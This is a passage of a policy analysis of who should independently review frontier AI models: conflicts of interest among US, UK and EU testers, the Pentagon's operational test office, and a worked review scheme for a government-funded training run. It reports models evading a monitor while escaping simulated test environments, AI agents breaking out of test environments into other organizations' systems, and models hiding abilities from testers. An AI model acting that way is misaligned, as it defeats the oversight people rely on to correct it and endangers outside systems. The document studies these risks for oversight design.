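The British institute's December report is evidence on the other side, because a department that cared only about selling AI would not have wanted to publish its findings. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which overseers rely on to spot bad intentions. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute also concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

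The report is only weak evidence that the institute is free of pressure, because it concerns an industry-wide trend and did not stop any release. If an institute free of pressure would publish such a report 90% of the time, and one under pressure 60% of the time, someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the chance that the institute is free at 60%. A report that a named company's new model was unsafe, published against that company's wishes, would be much stronger evidence. If a free institute would publish it half the time and a pressured one only 5% of the time, the same person, starting again from even odds, should put the chance at about 91%.

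The European Commission may soon provide evidence of that kind. In the summer of 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls the incidents the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules.

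Bloomberg reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations, perhaps that month. According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers on December 6. Faisal wrote that the decision might slip to January. The case is also legally uncertain because lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act reaches, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

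An investigation would show that the AI Office is willing to challenge powerful companies, but not that it is impartial, because both companies are American. The better test would be whether the office asked a European developer the same questions just as quickly if that developer's agents did the same thing.

The toughest American action is the hardest to interpret. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. The Commerce Department had ordered the company to block every foreign national from using them, "whether inside or outside the United States," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Officials feared hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Two weeks later the department let more than 100 US companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on June 30 Anthropic announced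 that the controls had been relaxed.

A department that cared only about promoting AI would have been unlikely to do this to a leading American company. But the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concluded that the basis was most likely a 2018 law under which the department can privately tell a company that it needs an export license. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

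If Anthropic was right, a consistent reviewer would have restricted those models as well. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This weakens the suspicion that officials singled out Anthropic, although a request is milder than an order.

The suspicion arose because the government was also a dissatisfied customer. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, as Bove recounted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). No public evidence shows that this dispute influenced the Commerce Department's order, but the order's secrecy prevents outsiders from ruling it out. A wish to punish a company can bias a review,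 just as a wish to help one can.

The Commerce Department expressed a dual mandate when it cleared Mythos 5 for some users in late June. A spokesman said it had worked to ensure that "America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). In its June 30 announcement, Anthropic promised to let federal officials test its frontier models before release. Bove pointed out that the company relied on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to avoid another confrontation. A company that has just lost its two best products for over two weeks may not feel free to refuse such cooperation, even though the government calls it voluntary.

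### Who should oversee frontier AI

Some politicians and researchers want a body more independent than any of these testers. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent agency that would license the most advanced models and hold its staff to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Britain's science secretary, Peter Kyle, said in 2024 that he would move the institute outside his department's direct control.

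The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a smaller change, a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still depend entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they choose. A clearinghouse could end the developer's control over who tests its model and who pays for the test, but the government would still have an interest in the result if it controlled the clearinghouse's budget.

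Others prefer to leave testing with a department that developers trust. At the White House in September 2026, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary agreement but has not explained how the government will verify this. OpenAI has asked for more money and support for the Commerce Department's center.

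Testers benefit from a company's trust, because engineers are more likely to explain a model's weak points to scientists who cannot fine their company. But testers who need the company's permission can become timid, because a company that dislikes one published report may refuse access to its next model. A legal right to test models would remove that fear. Engineers might become more guarded, but testers would at least see every model the law covers.

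Ball proposes a third arrangement, in which the government licenses several private bodies to oversee developers. Developers could choose to join one, and those that met its standards could not be sued under tort law when customers misused their models. The bodies would compete on cost and methods, and the government would supervise them to prevent them from weakening their standards to attract developers. Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly and would also have political and economic drawbacks.

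The size of the legal protection developers get for joining a private body limits how strict that body can be. Suppose a developer expects misuse lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year. It might join a body whose rules cost $20 million a year to follow, but it would do better to stay out if they cost $60 million. If two bodies offer the same protection, and one's rules cost $20 million while the other's cost $40 million, most developers will choose the cheaper one. The government would therefore have to set a minimum standard, so its own interest in growth could still weaken the rules. Private bodies would mainly help with speed and expertise.

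Critics say new legislation would protect the largest companies from competition. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. It also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture."

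Sacks has a point about costs, which are harder for smaller companies to bear. A $20 million assessment is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion a year and 40% for one earning $50 million. Exempting smaller developers would solve most of this problem, but the exemption has to be updated as the technology advances. Ball warns that if a law defines the frontier by a fixed threshold, ordinary companies' models will cross it within a few years.

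The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would slow Anthropic too. It could still help the leading companies if it stopped a challenger from catching up, so its details matter more than who proposed it. Large companies can also shape rules without a new law. As part of its truce with the government, Anthropic said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score weaknesses in models' safeguards. If the government adopts that scale, these four companies will have helped write the test used on other companies' models.

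### Which separation fits each government

| | Main conflict | Separation that would address it | Conflict that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Officials who promote and buy AI control the testers and can keep the results secret. | A testing body outside the executive departments, whose published findings the government must answer | The president could still decide not to act. |
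| United Kingdom | The department that seeks AI companies' investment runs the institute that tests their models. | An institute outside the department, with its own budget and a legal right to test | Ministers could still refuse to give anyone the power to stop a release. |
| European Union | One office promotes European AI and enforces the law against mostly foreign developers. | An enforcement staff separate from the promoters, and outside experts whose warnings the Commission must answer | Commissioners could still trade enforcement for growth or better relations with Washington. |

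After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Congress may be able to protect the leaders of a body that only investigates and informs from being fired at will, but probably not the leaders of an agency that can block models. Congress could therefore assign testing and restriction to different bodies. A protected body would test models and publish what it could, while a department would order developers to give that body access and would decide whether to restrict a model. The department would have to publicly accept or reject each finding within a fixed time, as the Energy Secretary does with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's recommendations.

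The testing body should also be able to examine models that the NSA decided not to designate, since an agency that wants to use a model for hacking should not be the only judge of how dangerous the model's hacking ability is. Much of this work would be secret, so GAO would need auditors with the right clearances.

Britain's Parliament can protect a regulator's leaders from dismissal. Moving the institute out of the science department would be fairly easy, because it already has its own staff and methods. The right to test models matters as much as the move, which would achieve little if developers could still withhold them. If Parliament also wanted someone to have the power to delay releases, it could give that power to a separate regulator that acts on the institute's findings. The institute's scientists could then keep some of the trust that helps them get useful information.

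The EU already has the power to restrict models and mainly needs to protect how officials use that power. EU case law limits how much discretion the Commission can hand to a separate agency, so separating promotion from oversight inside the Commission would be quicker. The Commission already does this with competition law, which it enforces through a different department from the one that promotes industry.

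The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. The Commission may act on an alert but is not required to. If it had to publish its reasons for not acting, it could less easily ignore a warning about a European company, or drop a case against an American one because of a trade dispute.

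## Arranging safety review for frontier AI that a government sponsors

Private companies build most frontier models with their own money, but governments also pay for AI projects, lend supercomputers to developers and order models for their armed forces. A government that does any of these things sponsors the work in the same sense that NIH sponsored the bird flu experiments. It can stop a project by withholding money or computers, and its officials want the results.

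### What safety review the present programs have

President Trump compared the Genesis Mission, the federal program for AI-driven science, to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) requires the Energy Department to build and run the program's platform, where researchers can train scientific AI models and use AI agents. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

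The department must vet the platform's users and follow cybersecurity and classification rules. These measures help keep out spies and thieves, but they don't require anyone to find out whether a new model is dangerous. The order also gives no outside reviewer the power to halt a training run.

The department may well test the models anyway. Its nuclear weapons agency has already tested some of Anthropic's models for knowledge that could help someone build a bomb. But it would be testing its own project under a deadline. The order gave it 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The department must report every year on research results and partnerships, but the order doesn't require it to report on safety, and the reports go to the president instead of Congress.

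Some of the research could itself be dangerous. Biotechnology is one of the mission's fields, and the order requires the department to look for robotic laboratories where AI could direct experiments. LawAI, a think tank, saw the mission as a chance to modernize oversight of research that people could misuse. The 2026 pathogen policy would apply if a federally funded laboratory used AI to make a virus more dangerous.

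The Defense Department buys models for its own use. In July 2025 it signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to prototype tools for logistics, intelligence and warfare. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit.

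According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), the papers also show that the military wanted an OpenAI tool with "minimal refusal rates." Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as questions about explosives. Refusals that protect the public from criminals may make a tool less useful to soldiers, so the military has a legitimate reason to want fewer of them. But the military, as the buyer, also decides how many safeguards it can safely remove.

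A developer's objection may not stop the work. After its dispute with Anthropic over military uses, the Department of Defense turned to other suppliers. In September 2026 it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Public computing programs in Europe are smaller and more open. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, gives companies and scientists free computing time for AI. Outside experts judge their applications mainly on quality and likely impact. A developer that then puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must follow the AI Act, which the European Commission enforces. The Commission also represents the EU on EuroHPC's governing board, so it would enforce the law on a model it had helped sponsor.

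In Britain, the science department that runs the AI Security Institute also pays for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. In Switzerland, two public universities and the national supercomputing center trained a language model, Apertus, on a public machine and published its weights in September 2025. Swiss law didn't require outside approval first. The risk was small because Apertus was well behind the frontier, but a stronger model could later be released the same way.

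| Program | Safety review | Who conducts it | Can the reviewer stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Checks on users and security, but no required review of models | The Energy Department | Yes, but it is also the sponsor. |
| US military contracts | Tests under the department's own rules | The armed services and the Pentagon's testing office | The testing office can delay some major programs but cannot veto them. |
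| EuroHPC | AI Act duties for general-purpose models on the market | The Commission | Yes, once a model is on the market. |
| Isambard-AI | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | The science department, through the institute | The institute cannot. |
| Apertus | The developers' own tests | The universities and the computing center | Only the sponsors and developers could. |

### Why the conflict is sharper when the government is the sponsor

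Secrecy keeps many people who might object to a project from doing so. Critics of the Atomic Energy Commission eventually obtained its estimate of 45,000 deaths because they knew enough to ask for it, but potential critics of a classified AI project may never learn that it exists. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, an approach that lawmakers called "ad-hoc." Some secrecy is sensible because publishing a model's weaknesses can help attackers, but a sponsor can use the same argument to hide a weakness it hasn't fixed.

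Military urgency also favors approval. In a January 2026 strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend. Hegseth wanted the department to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release and listed testing among possible "blockers" to remove. A new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

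Delay can cost soldiers their lives, so a military reviewer should take it seriously. But the amount of delay worth accepting depends on how dangerous a particular model is, which officials can't know until somebody has tested it. Hegseth decided that question for them before any testing. Haste can also hurt the troops it is meant to help, as it did when American soldiers in Vietnam received M16 rifles that jammed.

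The government may also be exempt from rules that bind companies. Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts systems supplied or used exclusively for military or national security purposes, whether by a government or a company. If an army and a hospital use the same system, the Act still applies to the hospital's use, but it does not apply to a version built only for the army, even though that version may be more dangerous.

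US policy has similar gaps. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test AI and assess its effects before using it for high-stakes decisions, but it exempted national security systems, including those that control weapons and handle intelligence. The Defense Department's 2023 rules for autonomous weapons required senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before use. But the deputy secretary, who worked for the department that wanted the weapon, could waive the review after deciding that the military need was urgent.

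In October 2026, Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a bill that would be a partial remedy. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported that it would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours, and worrying behavior by a model within seven days of finding it to be serious. The reports would help the department understand what it was buying, but they would go to a customer that might prefer to keep using a model it depended on.

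### The Pentagon's independent weapons tester

The Defense Department already has an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office tests weapons under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the position because the armed services were testing weapons they wanted to buy. The M16's failures and the poor test performance of the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun, were among the reasons. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for the position in 1983, as members of Congress recalled in a 2026 letter to Hegseth (U.S. Senate, 2026).

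The president appoints the director, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons, according to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The director can also take concerns straight to the Secretary without anyone's permission. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* sets out how the office reviews a major program:

1. The services cannot begin operational testing until the director approves the test plan and its funding in writing.
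2. The manufacturer's employees generally cannot help conduct the tests.
3. The director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. Congress's defense committees receive exactly the same report as the Secretary, who may add comments.
5. The department cannot decide to begin full production until the committees have the report.

The director has no veto, so the Secretary can buy a weapon despite a damning report. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has no veto either, but the director's office has one advantage over the board, because the sponsor must wait for its report. The law also makes each program pay for its own tests. Program managers could use this to underfund a test, which is presumably why the director must approve the funding as well as the plan.

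The office's record shows both the value and the limits of this design. In 1985 the Defense Secretary canceled the Sergeant York after operational tests, although the Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it. With the F-35 fighter, the requirement delayed the formal decision much more than it delayed the aircraft. The department approved full production only in March 2024, after the director's report, but by then the manufacturer had delivered about 1,000 aircraft under the rules for early production.

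This weakness matters more for AI because software has no slow first production run. The department wants to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models through its GenAI.mil service. If the department starts using a major program before the full production decision, the law requires only that the director report "as soon as practicable" afterwards.

### How the department cut its tester

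On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. He justified the cuts in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) by saying that the office had taken on redundant work that no statute required. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. He also put a Navy testing official in charge, although the Navy is one of the services whose weapons the office checks.

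GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lets outsiders compare the office's staff with its workload. It lists 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026, though the lawmakers' letter, citing the same audit, gives a starting figure of 126. The number of programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. If the office started with 89 positions, it had about three programs per position before the cuts, nearly six just after them, and about four by January.

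GAO found that the cuts streamlined some processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programs. For about two months, staff also had trouble getting test data managed by a contractor. The U.S. Senate letter quotes GAO's warning that troops might receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls." GAO identified a risk but didn't show that troops have received any such weapons, and it could take years of use, or a war, to find out.

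The services can also avoid the office's oversight by choosing a different route for a program. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a faster track for prototypes and quick purchases. GAO was concerned that the services might be using such routes to avoid testing. The referral problem recurs here because the sponsor's choice of route affects what the reviewer sees.

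Congress responded in December 2025 by requiring the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also barred cuts to several testing programs, including one on cyberattacks, until September 30, 2027, unless the department first sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. But the department missed a deadline to report on the effects of the cuts and had still not reported by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By the end of July, the department had also removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

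### The tester's role in AI

In December 2024, the office issued a manual for testing military AI, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Testers must keep some of their test data from the developers so that they can't train a system to pass, a rule that would be useful for any frontier model. Testers must also look for unexpected behavior that emerges as a system learns.

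However, the manual as issued does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and developers use both to make frontier models. The office planned to extend the manual once testing methods had matured. That was reasonable in 2024, but the department has since put frontier models on its classified networks. The Barrier Removal Board could also probably waive the manual's rules, because the manual is not a statute.

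The office's legal powers are harder to avoid. A $200 million contract is too small to count automatically as a major program, but the law lets the director designate smaller programs as major for operational testing. A director who used this power for frontier models could require an approved test plan and send Congress a report. But the office has 45 civilian positions for 173 programs, and it would need more people who understand AI. The president can also dismiss the director, who might therefore hesitate to slow one of the Secretary's priorities.

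### Proposals that put evaluator and sponsor together

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing agency. Their 2025 bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would instead have the Energy Department test any AI system whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

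The Energy Department is a sensible choice in some ways. It has supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances, so it could test whether a model helps people build weapons and keep the results secret. A new agency might need years to acquire all this. The bill also calls for independent outside assessments and blind evaluations, though only "to the extent feasible."

But the senators introduced the bill in September 2025, two months before Trump put the same department, which had already inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's development work, in charge of the Genesis Mission. If the bill became law now, officials who wanted companies to join the mission would work for the same secretary as officials testing those companies' models. The bill does not require the evaluators to have a separate budget or reporting line.

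The evaluators would also have little power. The bill bars a developer that refuses testing from releasing its model, but a developer that cooperates may release a model that fails every test. The bill defines deployment as providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, so it wouldn't stop a company from using an untested model internally. It might not bind the government's own projects either, because it applies to a "person," and courts usually presume that this word excludes the federal government.

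The bill's main strength is that it would give Congress evidence. The department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system within 360 days and update its plan every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Congress could fix the conflict of interest by keeping the tests in the department's laboratories but giving an outside body control of the test plans, results and reports. The scientists would keep their access to secure machines, and the Energy Secretary could not withhold a bad result.

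Other proposals would make the government a full partner in building frontier AI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI as capable as people. The recommendation covered long-term contracts and priority access to supplies but did not provide for safety review.

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) paid much more attention to review. One of his proposals is a public-private project, led by the United States and its allies, that would carry out frontier training runs in highly secure facilities. He argued that it could be safer and more legitimate than a project run by one country or by large technology companies. Several governments would have to agree, and companies could no longer cut corners to beat rivals.

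The allied governments' project would eventually absorb the remaining frontier efforts, which would also remove the outsiders who could check its work. Today a company can test a competitor's model and publish the flaws it finds. If every leading expert worked for the same project, a reviewer would have to hire people who had built the model or hoped to work on the next one. The allied governments might disagree about safety, but they would all have a stake in the project's success.

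Belfield also proposed an international agency that would check countries' rules and promote access to AI, and he openly gave it a dual mandate, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The dual mandate may be an acceptable compromise at the international level, where states can refuse to join an agency that offers them nothing. A government reviewing its own project doesn't need such an incentive, because it can order the project's staff to cooperate.

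### A worked review of one training run

Suppose the Energy Department pays a company $400 million to train a frontier model for science on a national laboratory's computers. Training takes 100 days, at $4 million a day. Belfield's stages for private developers can be adapted to this case: a risk assessment before training, checks during training, and a decision before release. The table assigns each task to a named body.

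| Stage | Referral | Testing | Halting | Reporting to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | The laboratory registers every run above a fixed amount of computing. | A testing office examines the company's safety plan. | A licensing commission can refuse approval. | The commission sends its decision and reasons. |
| During training | The laboratory gives the testing office a saved copy of the model every ten days. | The testing office tests each copy. | The commission's inspector at the laboratory can stop the run. | The commission reports any halt within two days. |
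| Before use | Any agency that wants the model, including the sponsor, must apply. | The testing office tests the finished model. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation also tests military uses. | The commission can refuse or limit use. | The testers send Congress the same reports as the sponsor. |

The testing office and the commission would both be outside the Energy and Defense Departments, and neither would have a duty to promote AI. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, keeping the two separate gives Congress a better chance of protecting the testing office's leaders from dismissal.

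Referral is automatic, so nobody at the Energy Department has to decide whether the run is dangerous enough for review. The department could still try to divide one large run into several small ones to avoid review. The law should therefore base referral on the total computing that goes into a model, and GAO should compare the register with the computers' logs.

Before training, the company would submit evidence about the model's likely capabilities, how the company will protect the weights, and which results should stop the run. The commission would have to decide within 60 days of receiving all the documents. If the company applies while the laboratory is still preparing its machines, the review might cause no delay.

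Testing during the run improves the chance of finding a problem early. Suppose a dangerous ability appears by day 70 and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. Tests on days 70, 80, 90 and 100 would together have about a 94% chance of detecting it, compared with 50% for a single test at the end. This assumes the tests miss the ability for unrelated reasons. If the model can hide the ability, or the testers ask the wrong questions every time, four tests may be no better than one. The testing office should therefore vary its methods and keep some of them secret from the company.

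False alarms would also cost money. If each of the ten tests has a 2% chance of wrongly stopping the run for five days, at $20 million per stop, the expected cost is $4 million, or 1% of the project's budget. The inspector could stop the run immediately, but only the commission could extend the stop beyond five days, which would limit the cost of one person's mistake.

Congress could enforce all this through the project's funding, because the project, unlike most private developers, depends on government money. The law that funds it could forbid the Energy Department to spend anything on training or using the model without the commission's written approval. If the president dismissed the commissioners, the money would stay blocked until their successors gave that approval. The successors could approve a dangerous model, but Congress would already have the testing office's report.

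Classified results should go to members of Congress and staff with the right clearances, and the testing office should publish a version without the dangerous details. The Defense Department should get no general exemption. In an emergency, the law could let the president personally approve a finished model for 30 days, in a written order sent immediately to Congress with the test results. The law shouldn't let anyone skip the review before training, because a model that takes 100 days to train is unlikely to help with an emergency that can't wait 60 days.
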